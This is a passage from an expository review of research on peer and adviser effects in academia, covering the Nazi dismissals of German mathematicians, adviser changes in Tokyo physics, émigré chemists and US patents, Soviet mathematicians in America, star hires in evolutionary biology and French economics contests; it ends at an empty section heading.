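One outcome is whether student *i*, who finished in department *d* in year *t*, published the dissertation in a top journal. β₂ is the effect of one more point of faculty quality, and β₃ is the effect of one more student per professor. The cohort term accounts for whatever affected all students who finished in the same year, and the department term accounts for lasting differences between departments.

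Directly estimating the effect of professors' quality on their doctoral students would mislead, because outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to write their dissertations. The quality scores also contain errors, because the citation database has misspelt names and gives only first initials, and citations capture only part of what makes a professor useful to students. Such errors tend to make the effect of quality look smaller than it is.

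Waldinger therefore used only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused. Suppose the dismissals lowered a department's quality by 2 points, and the share of its students who published their dissertations fell by 10 percentage points compared with departments that lost nobody. If nothing else had changed, each point of lost quality would have reduced that share by 5 percentage points.

The dismissals also left the remaining professors with more students each. For example, a department with 120 students and six professors would go from 20 students per professor to 30 after two dismissals. Waldinger accounted for this with a second instrumental variable, the rise in the student-to-faculty ratio that the dismissals caused. Departments such as Cologne help separate the effect of this ratio from the effect of faculty quality. Cologne lost two of its six mathematicians, which raised the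 ratio, but the average quality of its faculty also rose.

He counted all of a department's mathematics students in the ratio, not just its doctoral students, because good professors may persuade more people to take a doctorate. The number of doctoral students would then partly reflect faculty quality. He used the count from three years before each doctoral student finished, when that student's contemporaries were still taking courses.

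### The size of the effects

Waldinger reports the effects of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation. The table lists them alongside the sample averages and the raw gap between students from the ten best departments and all other students.

| Outcome | Average | Top ten departments | Other departments | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | 29.5% | 18.3% | +13 points |
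| Became a full professor | 18.7% | 25.0% | 12.1% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 29.9% | 37.8% | 21.6% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 16.6 | 5.5 | +6.3 |

These effects are large. A rise of one standard deviation from the average would increase the share of students who publish their dissertations from about one in four to more than one in three, and would raise lifetime citations by more than half. The 16-point effect on having any citations at all shows that the benefit spread beyond a few highly cited students. Those few could have driven the average increase in citations, since only 3% of the students ever had more than 100.

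If five departments score 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, the standard deviation is about 2.1, so raising a department from 1 by one standard deviation would take it past every other department except the best. German mathematics was probably lopsided in a similar way, since the 18% of professors whom the government dismissed had drawn 47% of the citations, and one standard deviation was therefore a big step for an ordinary department. In three of the four rows, that step changed students' outcomes by roughly as much as the gap between the top ten departments and the rest.

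### Could something else have hurt the students?

Nazi policy affected students in many ways, but most of the measures applied to every university. The government capped first-year enrolment in 1934, for example, though fewer students enrolled than the cap allowed. Comparing students who finished in the same year removes such nationwide influences. Waldinger also reports that departments with and without dismissals followed similar trends before 1933, and that the results did not change when professors' quality was measured by publications up to 1938.

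If able Jewish students had clustered in departments with many Jewish professors, their flight would have lowered average outcomes there even if the remaining students had lost nothing. The records do not list students' religion, so Waldinger treated anyone who emigrated between 1933 and 1945 as Jewish. By that measure, only about four Jewish students a year disappeared from the later doctoral cohorts, and leaving out all Jewish students did not change the results. The measure misses Jewish students who never escaped, but there were probably too few of them to matter much.

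Transfers are harder to account for. The average student changed university once, and about 30% did so at least twice. After 1933, an ambitious student had less reason to go to Göttingen. If such students went to departments that had lost nobody, outcomes would fall at Göttingen and rise elsewhere, and the comparison would overstate how much the dismissals harmed individual students. Some of Waldinger's estimates adjust for the father's occupation, which captures part of a student's background but is a poor measure of mathematical talent.

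Because a dissertation took about three years, most students who finished by 1935 had chosen their department before the dismissals. Sorting is a smaller problem for them, but they spent less time in the weakened departments. Those who finished in 1938 had usually started their dissertations around 1935 and could have avoided Göttingen. The data also omit students who gave up. If the weakest of those who lost a supervisor dropped out, the remaining students would look better and the estimated effects would be too small.

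Students may have suffered because they lost their own supervisor or because the whole department declined. The measure of faculty quality cannot separate these explanations, because it is a department average and changes equally for everyone who finishes there in the same year. Suppose five professors score 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 3, and the government dismisses the first. The average falls to 1.5 for all their students, although some lost their supervisor and others only a lecturer. The measured effect could come from a moderate loss for all of them or a severe loss for a few.

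Times Higher Education reported in 2010 that Waldinger had found the greatest harm among students of highly cited professors. This suggests that losing the supervisor mattered most, although many highly cited professors worked at Göttingen or Berlin, where students also lost much of the rest of their department.

### Physics students in Tokyo who changed advisers

The physics department of the University of Tokyo provides a cleaner test, because students there usually lost one adviser while the rest of the department stayed in place. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) studies students between 1970 and the mid-2000s whose advisers retired, moved to another university or died. The students usually stayed in the programme and continued their research under another professor.

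Japanese students join an adviser's laboratory at the start of a two-year master's degree and must write an original thesis before they can begin a doctorate. Kikuchi and Nakajima could therefore compare each student's publications during the master's with those during the doctorate, which controls for lasting differences in ability between students. They then compared students whose adviser left with earlier students whom the same adviser had supervised throughout.

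On average, changing advisers had no statistically significant effect on a student's progress. Differences between advisers can cancel out in that average, because some students moved to a better adviser and others to a worse one. If half publish one more paper as a result and half publish one fewer, the average change is zero, but their results become more spread out. Kikuchi and Nakajima used that extra spread to estimate how much advisers differ.

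Let σ be the standard deviation of adviser quality, measured by the adviser's effect on students' output, and ρ the correlation between the quality of the old adviser and that of the new one. Changing advisers adds

2σ²(1 − ρ)

to the average squared difference between the two groups of students. Since ρ cannot be lower than −1, this is at most 4σ². Dividing the measured increase by four therefore gives the smallest value of σ² that fits the data.

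The most cautious estimate of σ² was 0.0489, which makes σ about 0.22, or 0.54 standard deviations of the students' own research scores. Those scores count articles in 12 leading journals and divide the credit among coauthors. An adviser one standard deviation better than average added 0.64 first-authored papers in those journals, although the average doctoral student published only 0.39. An adviser one standard deviation below average could have subtracted at most 0.39, so much of the spread probably comes from a few advisers whose students did exceptionally well.

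Advisers might simply have put their students' names on joint work, so Kikuchi and Nakajima repeated the analysis without crediting students for any paper written with their adviser. The estimates were lower but still statistically significant, though some only weakly. Students might also have foreseen a retirement when they chose a laboratory. Counting only moves and deaths, which are harder to predict, gave larger estimates. When the researchers pretended that each change had happened one cohort earlier, they found no consistent effect.

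The result depends on how Kikuchi and Nakajima chose the comparison group. Student outcomes were only slightly more variable after an adviser left than in that adviser's previous cohort. The difference was considerable when the researchers matched departing advisers to similar ones who had stayed. Matching is reasonable, since professors close to retirement differ from others, but it makes the estimate less direct than it first appears.

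They also looked at students who kept their adviser but lost another professor in a closely related field. In most versions of the analysis, this loss had no statistically significant effect on the students' results. In the one version where it did, the other professor had about a third as much influence as the adviser. This suggests that students learn mainly from one person. In Tokyo, however, research seminars run by the adviser made up two-thirds of the credits for the master's degree, whereas German mathematics students attended lectures by many professors and may have depended more on the whole department.

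Tokyo also shows why losing an adviser was so damaging in Germany. Students in Tokyo moved to a colleague of their adviser who might be better or worse, whereas students at Göttingen had to choose from those who remained after the department lost most of its best people. Many of the vacant chairs stayed empty for years.

### Why students lost more than professors

Waldinger found no detectable loss among the professors who stayed. He explains the contrast by saying that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university, so they depend on the people around them, while professors can rely on coauthors elsewhere.

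This is plausible, but many German students had some outside contacts because they had studied at more than one university. A direct test would compare students with and without such contacts. If Waldinger is right, those with contacts should have lost less from the dismissals.

Kikuchi and Nakajima suggest a different explanation, that knowledge may pass more effectively from an expert to a beginner than between people of equal expertise. A student who never learns to choose a good problem may publish less for decades, while a professor has already learned this. Age would then matter less than whether someone is still in training, which fits Waldinger's finding that professors under 50 were no more affected than older ones.

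The closeness of the working relationship may explain the difference between students and colleagues as much as the students' inexperience does. A supervisor and a student work on the same problem for years, but two professors in a department may never discuss their research. Professors who lost a good coauthor did suffer, at least in physics and chemistry.

Supervisors also help students find jobs. A famous professor's recommendation could win a student a university post, while a professor who already had a chair no longer needed recommendations. This could explain part of the 10-point effect on the chance of becoming a full professor. It explains the effect on citations less well, though a better job also gives a mathematician more time to write papers that get cited.

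Some modern evidence suggests that an adviser's standing matters for placement. In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), students of mid- and late-career advisers were more likely to get academic jobs at top American institutions, while students of early-career advisers had more coauthors during their training. These are only correlations, and students who want such jobs may seek out established advisers.

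The contrast between students and professors is also less certain than it looks, because the student results cover only mathematics, the subject in which Waldinger's evidence that professors' output didn't fall is weakest. Waldinger could compare each professor's output before and after the dismissals, but a student finishes a doctorate only once, so he had to compare earlier students with later ones. A change in who chose to study at Göttingen could therefore explain some of the students' apparent loss, but it couldn't explain a change in the output of a professor who stayed.

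### Sorting and crowding in later doctoral programmes

Studies without a natural experiment give less reason to think that good departments and advisers help their students. *Dissertation Paths*, a study of doctoral training in economics, finds that students of prolific advisers publish more. But comparisons of whole schools give much weaker evidence that the advisers cause this, which suggests that successful advisers mostly attract students who would have done well anyway. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for the advisers' own research output, the characteristic closest to Waldinger's measure of quality.

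*The Role of Early-Career University Prestige Stratification on the Future Academic Performance* (González-Sauri and Rossello, 2022) compares 766 science and engineering graduates whom Mexican universities hired between 1992 and 2016. It matches people with similar characteristics and similar training or first jobs, and its results challenge the idea that a prestigious university leads to better later performance. This conflicts with Waldinger's results less than it seems to, because prestige is an imperfect guide to the quality of the professors. Everyone in the Mexican sample had also already obtained a university post, so the study cannot detect the benefit of a good department to students who would otherwise have left academia.

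Crowding is another possible cause of the German students' loss. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) notes that students in large groups compete for their mentor's attention and see less of the mentor. Times Higher Education reported that Waldinger had ruled out higher student-to-faculty ratios as the cause. His ratio covers whole departments, so it could miss crowding around the one or two professors most doctoral students wanted as supervisors. In economics, however, *Dissertation Paths* found that students' total output rose in proportion to enrolment, with no sign that larger classes reduced output per student.

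Waldinger concluded that governments should set up large doctoral programmes at a few high-quality universities. His estimates support part of this advice. Moving a strong professor from one university to another helps students at the second but hurts those at the first, so gathering the best professors in a few places need not benefit students overall. The benefit comes from larger programmes, which let more students train where the best professors work. It depends on each professor being able to take on more students without helping each of them less.

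## Émigré scientists as a source of ideas and of competition

Some of the scientists whom the Nazis expelled went to work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, estimated that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigré chemists' research fields. Sixty years later, the collapse of the Soviet Union brought several hundred mathematicians to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that Americans working on the same topics as the newcomers then published less. Established researchers gained little or nothing in either case, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

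### Émigré chemists and American patents

Chemists patent much of what they discover, so patents measure invention better in chemistry than in physics, where émigrés often did secret work. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, in its 2013 working paper version, covers all 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

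The researchers then looked up every American patent that any of the 535 obtained between 1920 and 1970. These patents fell into 166 of the Patent Office's technology classes, each of which counts as a research field. Thirteen émigrés held patents, which covered 60 of the fields. The other 106 fields, which served as the comparison group, contained patents only by other German and Austrian chemists.

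| Average per field and year | Émigré fields, before 1933 | Émigré fields, after | Other fields, before 1933 | Other fields, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents by American inventors | 149.3 | 287.3 | 218.4 | 248.6 |
| Inventors new to the field | 116.1 | 179.3 | 175.1 | 162.8 |
| Inventors new to all 166 fields | 92.0 | 112.1 | 143.8 | 109.0 |

The patent counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. The annual counts rose by 138.0 in the émigré fields and 30.2 in the others, a difference of about 108 patents. Adjusting for patenting by foreigners, the age of the field and agreements between rival firms to share patents reduces this difference to 75.4. The 31% is 75.4 divided by 240.9, the average in the comparison fields. The émigré fields had fewer patents to begin with, so the same increase is about half of their earlier average.

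The two groups of fields followed similar paths before 1933, and the gap between them was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s. Fields with three or more émigré patents gained about 130 patents a year. Fields with only one gained about 17, an increase that could be due to chance.

Émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the fields in which dismissed chemists had held American patents before 1933. The chemists are unlikely to have picked those fields with later American prospects in mind. With this method, they estimated an even larger increase, 71%. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

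The instrument works only if nothing else, such as wartime demand, made the dismissed chemists' fields grow faster after 1933. Those fields resembled the others in age and foreign patenting before 1933, which is reassuring. But when the researchers allowed each field to follow its own earlier trend, the estimates became less precise and some shrank.

The émigré professors' own patents account for only a small part of the effect. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 fields comes to about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for each field it belongs to, but the professors obtained only 157 patents in five decades. Moser and colleagues argue that the professors were part of a broader movement. They identified 34 younger German chemists who also came to the United States, and found that younger émigrés patented in the professors' fields. The 31% increase is therefore best read as the effect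 of that whole movement.

### New inventors in the émigrés' fields

The increase did not come from people who were already inventing. Moser and colleagues tracked 210,410 Americans who had patented in these fields before 1933. The chance of obtaining a patent in a given year fell from 9.7% to 1.5% among those who had worked mostly in émigré fields, and from 9.8% to 1.3% among the others. Both rates fell largely because three quarters of these inventors only ever had one patent, which they obtained before 1933. After adjustment for career stage, inventors with more of their patents in émigré fields became slightly less likely to patent again.

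The émigré fields attracted newcomers. About 58 more American inventors entered each émigré field every year than expected from the comparison fields, an increase of 35%. Of these, 44 had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Moser and colleagues infer that total invention grew rather than just shifting between fields. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the newcomers might otherwise have invented something outside the 166 fields. The same doubt applies to the outsiders who enter a field after its star dies.

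Some newcomers worked with the émigrés directly. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré obtained 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, the latter mostly in émigré fields and mostly without the émigré. Another 154 people who patented with members of this group show a similar pattern. These figures have no comparison group, and many of the 47 were probably too young to have patented before 1933. Together the two groups obtained at most about 2,100 patents after 1933, fewer than the extra patents estimated for a single average year. If the émigrés caused most of the increase, they must have done so mainly through people who never patented with them or with their co-inventors.

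### Which American mathematicians the Soviet influx affected

Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades. In 1936 the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin was accused in a political campaign of saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues soon stopped publishing abroad. The two countries came to specialise in different topics, partly by chance. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school of probability and related subjects in Moscow, while John Milnor and Raoul Bott built up the topology of manifolds in the United States. By the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but 0.06 for every American paper in statistics.

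After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008 these newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the 29,392 Americans who had been active before 1990.

Borjas and Doran measured how exposed each American was by comparing the topics of that person's earlier papers with the topics of all Soviet papers. One of their measures is

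overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |a_j − s_j|

where a_j is the share of the American's papers in field *j* and s_j is the share of Soviet papers in that field. Suppose an American divides her papers equally between differential equations and statistics, while the Soviet shares are 90% and 10%. Her overlap is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. Another measure is the correlation between the two sets of shares.

In a difference-in-differences comparison, an American whose topics were perfectly correlated with the Soviet ones published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose topics were uncorrelated. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Few people lost that much, because hardly anyone's topics overlapped completely with the Soviet ones. Avner Friedman had the highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans, at 0.63, and the average for thesis advisers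 was 0.09.

Researchers early in their careers lost the most. Perfect correlation raised the risk that a researcher would stop publishing by about half overall, but roughly tripled it for those within ten years of their first paper. The most exposed quarter of Americans also wrote about 18% fewer papers in the most-cited tenth, while the least exposed quarter showed no clear change.

New ideas did reach the Americans. Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled. The measured losses are therefore net of any benefit from these ideas. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré showed neither a fall nor a rise in highly cited work, though they may have been stronger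 mathematicians to begin with.

### How fixed posts and pages turn talent into a loss

Suppose a country has 100 researchers in 100 posts, and its journals print 200 papers a year, two by each researcher. Five émigrés arrive and write four good papers each. If the number of posts and pages stays fixed, five incumbents lose their posts, and the émigrés' 20 papers replace 20 by incumbents. The incumbents' output falls from 200 papers to 180, even if all of them have learned from the newcomers. If the country adds five posts and the journals add room for 20 papers, the incumbents need not lose anything. If the journals grow further, the incumbents can gain from the new ideas.

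The number of faculty jobs in American mathematics was nearly fixed. Departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–1991 and 6,147 four years later, and the number at the leading departments fell. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty in 1991–1992. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb Soviet mathematicians, and all refused.

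Some Americans moved to weaker institutions. Mathematicians whose department later hired an émigré were about 5 percentage points more likely to move, and 10 points more likely if they had first published after 1980. Borjas and Doran estimate that those who moved went to institutions that produced 91% fewer papers. This estimate probably exaggerates the damage because it does not adjust for the standing of the department a person left. Elite departments hired many of the émigrés, and people who leave an elite department usually go somewhere smaller, which may explain much of the gap.

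To estimate the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the existing American mathematicians would have published without the influx. They used a different method for each of the two periods.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for existing Americans, no influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Actual output of existing Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Output of émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
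| Actual total minus prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither total differs significantly from the prediction, so the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the missing American ones. But the totals leave out Americans who began publishing after 1989, and the growth in chemistry came from newcomers. Borjas and Doran examined some of these later Americans separately, as students. Students of émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, while students of exposed American advisers published fewer. Only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser, so the net effect on the average student was slightly negative. This result is less reliable because students and advisers choose each other, and it does not show whether more people entered the field.

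### Did the émigrés cause the losses?

The losses might have occurred without emigration if Soviet-style mathematics attracted less funding or interest after the Cold War. To account for this, Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis while allowing each of 63 fields to rise or fall in its own way every year, and the losses remained about as large. The comparison would also be misleading if the less exposed Americans had gained from Soviet ideas, but only 5% of the references in the ten most American fields were to work in Soviet-dominated fields.

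The losses may not have required anyone to move, since after 1992 mathematicians still in Russia could also compete for space in Western journals. Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians published in more international journals. These two factors explained about 80% of the differences among the ten largest countries, but ten is a very small sample. Individual countries fit the pattern less well. India received only eight émigrés, yet its exposed mathematicians had large losses. The émigrés who went to Israel equalled 12% of its existing mathematicians, but the estimated loss there could easily be due to chance.

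The losses had not faded by 2000–2008. In the model described at the start, newcomers reduce productivity while resources are fixed and raise it once resources have grown in proportion. American mathematics apparently never reached the second stage, since federal funding for university mathematics research fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s.

A count of papers cannot show whether mathematics itself was worse off. Total citations were somewhat higher than predicted, though not significantly. Borjas and Doran allow that slightly more interesting theorems may have replaced others. They add that a less interesting proof can later become the basis of an important one, so losing it could still harm mathematics.

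### The mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union

If competition caused the American losses, mathematicians who lost rivals should have gained. In *Which Peers Matter* (2015), Borjas and Doran tested this on mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union. They used the Jewish share of a person's peers as an instrument, identifying Jewish mathematicians by surname. About 17% of those identified as Jewish emigrated, compared with 8% of the others.

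The table shows how losing 10% of each kind of peer affected the output of the mathematicians who stayed. Before 1992, they had published about 0.8 papers a year. The final row covers only the 5% of mathematicians whose coauthors were, on average, the best.

| Peers lost | Change in papers | 95% confidence interval, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| People on the same topics | +7% | −1% to +14% |
| Department colleagues | +6% | −3% to +15% |
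| Coauthors, for most mathematicians | 0% | −5% to +4% |
| Coauthors, for those with the best ones | −8% | −13% to −3% |

In this version of the analysis, only the loss of outstanding coauthors had an effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. Losing department colleagues appeared to help almost as much as losing rivals on the same topic. The difference between these two losses is much clearer in leading journals, where people published more after losing same-topic rivals but not after losing department colleagues.

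Mathematicians who had lost rivals to emigration published more even when Borjas and Doran counted only papers in leading journals. They made this check because the gain might have come only from space that émigrés left in Russian-language journals when they stopped submitting papers there. They counted papers in about 40 top international journals after 1992 and in the three top Soviet journals before then, because the authorities had restricted publishing abroad. The mathematicians who stayed may also have gained better posts, since Soviet scientists often waited years for someone to retire.

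Losing outstanding coauthors reduced even the output that scientists produced without any émigré, by about 5% for every 10% of their coauthors who left. In their VoxEU column, Borjas and Doran argue that collaboration could increase total output when scientists compete for scarce resources. The Soviet evidence supports this only for work with outstanding people, and in the United States, scientists who collaborated with émigrés saw neither a loss nor a gain in output.

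### When arrivals help and when they crowd out

Chemistry had more room to grow than mathematics because the Patent Office does not limit how many patents it grants each year, and both universities and industrial firms could hire chemists. A mathematician who loses a university post has fewer other places to do research. This could explain the different results, but neither study tested it by comparing fields whose funding grew with fields whose funding did not.

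New ideas help most when few people have already built careers on the topic. Before 1933, American inventors had obtained about a third fewer patents in the émigré chemists' fields than in the comparison fields, so Americans had more to learn from the émigrés and fewer of them could be displaced. The exposed American mathematicians had spent years on topics in which Soviet researchers were strong. Some Soviet results were new to them, but the émigrés were also qualified for the same jobs.

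Part of the contrast also comes from what each study measured. Moser and colleagues counted all American patents in a field, including those by newcomers, whereas Borjas and Doran mainly counted papers by people who were already active. Moser and colleagues would have found no benefit from the émigrés if they had followed only established inventors. Counting every American who entered the Soviet-style fields after 1992 might have shown Borjas and Doran a smaller loss, though those entrants would also have competed for the fixed number of posts and journal pages.

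## What happens when a department hires or loses a star

The émigrés moved because a government had expelled them or a state had collapsed, but most stars move because a university makes them an offer. Sorting is therefore a serious problem for anyone studying how stars affect their new colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues tried to address this by following departments of evolutionary biology before and after a star arrived. A study of French economists goes further by using a contest in which universities could not choose their new professors.

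### Who counts as a star, and what counts as an arrival

Agrawal and colleagues defined each university's evolutionary biology department by publications rather than administrative unit. They started from four journals run by societies of evolutionary biologists and collected every article those journals had cited, almost 150,000 in all. They counted everyone at a university who had written one of these articles as part of its department, even people who worked in chemistry or statistics. They weighted each article by the citations it received from the four journals within five years.

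A scientist counted as a star in any year when the citation-weighted total of their past papers ranked in the top 10%. This definition favours established scientists over promising ones. Stars produced about six times as much as other scientists each year.

An arrival is the first time, from 1985 onwards, that a department recruited someone who was already a star. Of the 140 departments, 106 recruited a star and the other 34 served as a comparison group.

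The researchers compared each department's output in each year with its output in the year before the star came, adjusting for lasting differences between departments and for changes that affected all of them. Output was flat for the ten years before the star arrived, rose within about two years, and stayed higher for the eight years plotted.

| After the first star arrived | Change | 95% confidence interval, approximate |
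|---|---|---|
| Department output, including the star's papers | +47% | +22% to +76% |
| Department output, without the star's papers | +46% | +21% to +75% |
| Output per incumbent | −6% | −24% to +17% |
| Quality of new recruits | +64% | +16% to +131% |

The first two rows adjust for the number of scientists, so a department does not look more productive just because it grew. Excluding the star's own papers makes almost no difference, although papers colleagues wrote with the star still count towards the colleagues' output.

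Better recruits account for most of the gain. Their quality is measured by the average citation-weighted total of papers they had published before arriving, so the star's help cannot explain the increase. The typical recruit had already been publishing elsewhere for almost ten years, which means most were not students following a supervisor. The result for incumbents is less certain than "no effect" suggests, because the confidence interval includes both sizeable gains and sizeable losses.

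### Colleagues on the star's topic and everyone else

The average for incumbents may also combine gains for some with losses for others. Agrawal and colleagues counted a scientist as related to the star if the scientist had cited at least one of the star's papers before the star arrived. Only 9% of incumbents had.

| After the first star arrived | Related to the star | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' output | +96% | −16% |
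| Quality of new recruits | +417% | +53% |

Related incumbents roughly doubled their output, though the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 8% to more than 250%. Before the star came, they had produced about 6% of all incumbents' output, so doubling it added about 6% to the total. A fall of about 6% in unrelated incumbents' output would cancel that gain. Their output fell by an estimated 16%, but this fall could be due to chance.

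Much of the gain for related incumbents came through joint work with the star. When the researchers accounted for the number of these collaborations, the remaining effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. They report that their main results held when they divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

Competition for vacant posts could explain why a star's arrival might hurt incumbents who work on unrelated topics. In the researchers' model, a department has a fixed number of posts and fills them with the best applicants, whatever their topic. A star makes the department more attractive to everyone, but especially to people who share the star's interests. Suppose a department has four posts to fill, and the numbers below are the applicants' quality scores.

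| | Applicants on the star's topic | Applicants on the other topic | Department hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the star | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10 and 8 from each |
| With the star | 14, 12, 10, 8 | 11, 9, 7, 5 | 14, 12 and 10 from the first, 11 from the second |

The average recruit improves on both topics, from 9 to 12 on the star's and from 9 to 11 on the other. But specialists in the other topic gain one new colleague instead of two. In the model, the number of posts that shift towards the star's topic is

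(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ + b₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rises in applicants' quality on the star's topic and the other topic, and b₁ and b₂ measure how fast quality falls with each further hire. In the example this is (4 − 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, or one post after rounding.

### Were the departments already rising?

A large donation could let a department hire a star and then several other good people, in which case the star would not be the reason for the later success. Output was flat before the stars arrived, which is evidence against a slow improvement that had begun years earlier, but new money could still have arrived in the same year as the star.

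Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at developmental biology in the same universities. It has a similar administration to evolutionary biology but little intellectual connection with it, so a star in one should not affect research in the other, whereas new money for the whole university should help both. The developmental biologists' output rose by about 9%, which could be due to chance, and the evolutionary biologists gained about 40% relative to them. Adjusting for grants from the US National Science Foundation left the results much the same. A private gift to evolutionary biology alone could still explain part of the gain.

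The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers accounted for each department's own long-term trend, the estimated increase in output fell from 46% to 22%, while the estimated increase in recruits' quality grew from 64% to 180%. Some departments may have been improving anyway, or the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect that built up slowly. The researchers treat the results as suggestive.

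After a star arrived, output rose by about 76% in departments outside the top 25 but did not rise in the top 25. This makes sense if a star adds proportionally more to a weaker department. But the researchers also estimated that incumbents' output in the top 25 fell by 46%, a striking result that they don't discuss. They ranked departments by output in the year before the star came, so the top 25 probably included some that had just had an unusually good year and whose output would have fallen even without a star. The same problem would exaggerate the gains of lower-ranked departments.

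### French economists whom universities could not refuse

Until 2015, economists in French public universities usually became full professors through a national contest. A jury ranked the winners, who then chose in turn from the available posts. A university could not reject the person who chose it. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research* (2020), Bosquet, Combes and colleagues used seven of these contests, each with 15 to 33 posts, to study peer effects in 83 departments.

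They concentrated on the last ten winners in each contest, who had little choice of post. The winner ranked third from last chose among three posts, and the last winner took the one that remained. A department that needed a professor could therefore receive a labour economist or a specialist in finance almost at random. These newcomers published about twice as much as economists who had not won a contest, though they were not stars.

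The researchers checked whether the winners had still managed to choose departments that were strong in their own fields. Once they accounted for distance from the winner's previous university, a department's strength made no clear difference to where winners went. A professor who moved only a short distance might commute in to teach but do research elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only moves of more than 250 kilometres and found similar results.

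The finding of no peer effect across whole departments comes from ordinary regressions that did not use the contest. One estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, but another, which measured each researcher's output field by field, was close to zero and much more precise.

Colleagues' output within the same field did matter. Bosquet and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.30 (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.54) using the last ten arrivals as an instrumental variable. Their ordinary regressions gave 0.69, and the published version gives about 0.6.

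An effect of 0.30 means that a researcher writes 0.3 more papers when their colleagues' average output in that field rises by one paper a year. The average covers everyone else in the department, including people who never work in the field. The average researcher had about 68 colleagues, so such a rise would take about 68 more papers a year in that field, rather than one extra paper from a single colleague.

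If one colleague writes one more paper a year, the average rises by 1/68, and each of the others writes 0.30/68 more, or about 0.004 papers a year. Over all 68 people, that adds up to 0.3, so a professor who publishes one paper a year in a field would lead to about 0.3 more papers a year from everyone else combined. The 0.6 is in the same unit.

Some of this gain may not be extra research. The published version (Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, 2022) reports that part of the effect came from researchers switching fields. If the arrival of a finance specialist leads a colleague to write one more paper on finance and one fewer on labour markets, output in finance rises but the colleague's total stays the same. This could also help explain why no effect appeared for whole departments.

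Bosquet and colleagues argue that newcomers helped mainly through advice and contacts, not joint papers. They split the 0.30 into 0.04 for papers written alone, 0.11 for papers written with local colleagues and 0.15 for papers written only with outside coauthors. Only the last figure was statistically significant. However, the order of the three is reversed in the ordinary regressions, so the evidence on how newcomers helped is weak.

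Women gained less than men. The contest-based estimate was 0.44 for men, while the estimate for women was slightly negative and could be due to chance. Ordinary regressions suggest that men benefited most from other men, and that the benefit in every other gender pairing was at most about half as large. Too few women entered the contest for the researchers to use it to check this. They also could not tell whether men offered women less help or women were more reluctant to approach male colleagues.

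Older researchers also gained less. The contest-based estimates imply an effect of about 0.6 at age 35 and none at about 56. This fits the evidence that stars' deaths did the most harm to coauthors who were early in their careers.

### A test that detects a link without measuring it

An ordinary regression can miss a peer effect that does not follow a straight line. Suppose researchers write 2 papers a year in departments where their colleagues average 1, 3 where colleagues average 2, and 2 where colleagues average 3. Their output varies with their colleagues' output, but the best-fitting straight line is flat.

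In August 2026, the economists Comola, Comunello and Gupta proposed a test for links of any shape in *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* and applied it to the French data. They first predicted each researcher's output as if colleagues had no influence. They then checked whether the errors in those predictions were related to a set of curves of many different shapes, based on the number of colleagues and on how much the colleagues published. The test statistic is

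S = (Q − q)/√(2q)

where *q* is the number of curves and *Q* measures how strongly the errors are related to them. If colleagues have no influence, *Q* should be close to *q*. With 34 curves, as in one of the tests on whole departments, *Q* would exceed about 48 by chance only 5% of the time.

The test rejected the hypothesis of no spillovers in all six versions of the analysis, including the two in which the original regressions had found no effect of whole departments. But it doesn't show the size or direction of the effect, because the economists never estimated the curves and *Q* treats positive and negative relationships alike. Colleagues might have helped one another, competed for resources, or done both. Five of the six versions also had 771,498 observations, enough to detect a very small link.

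The test does not settle whether colleagues caused the link either, because it re-examines the ordinary regressions and not the contest-based ones. Sorting or shared luck could still be responsible. The rule for rejecting "no spillovers" is also lenient. The economists run three tests, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reject if any one of them does, so the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%. This matters less for the results on whole departments, where at least two of the three tests rejected.

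### When a star leaves

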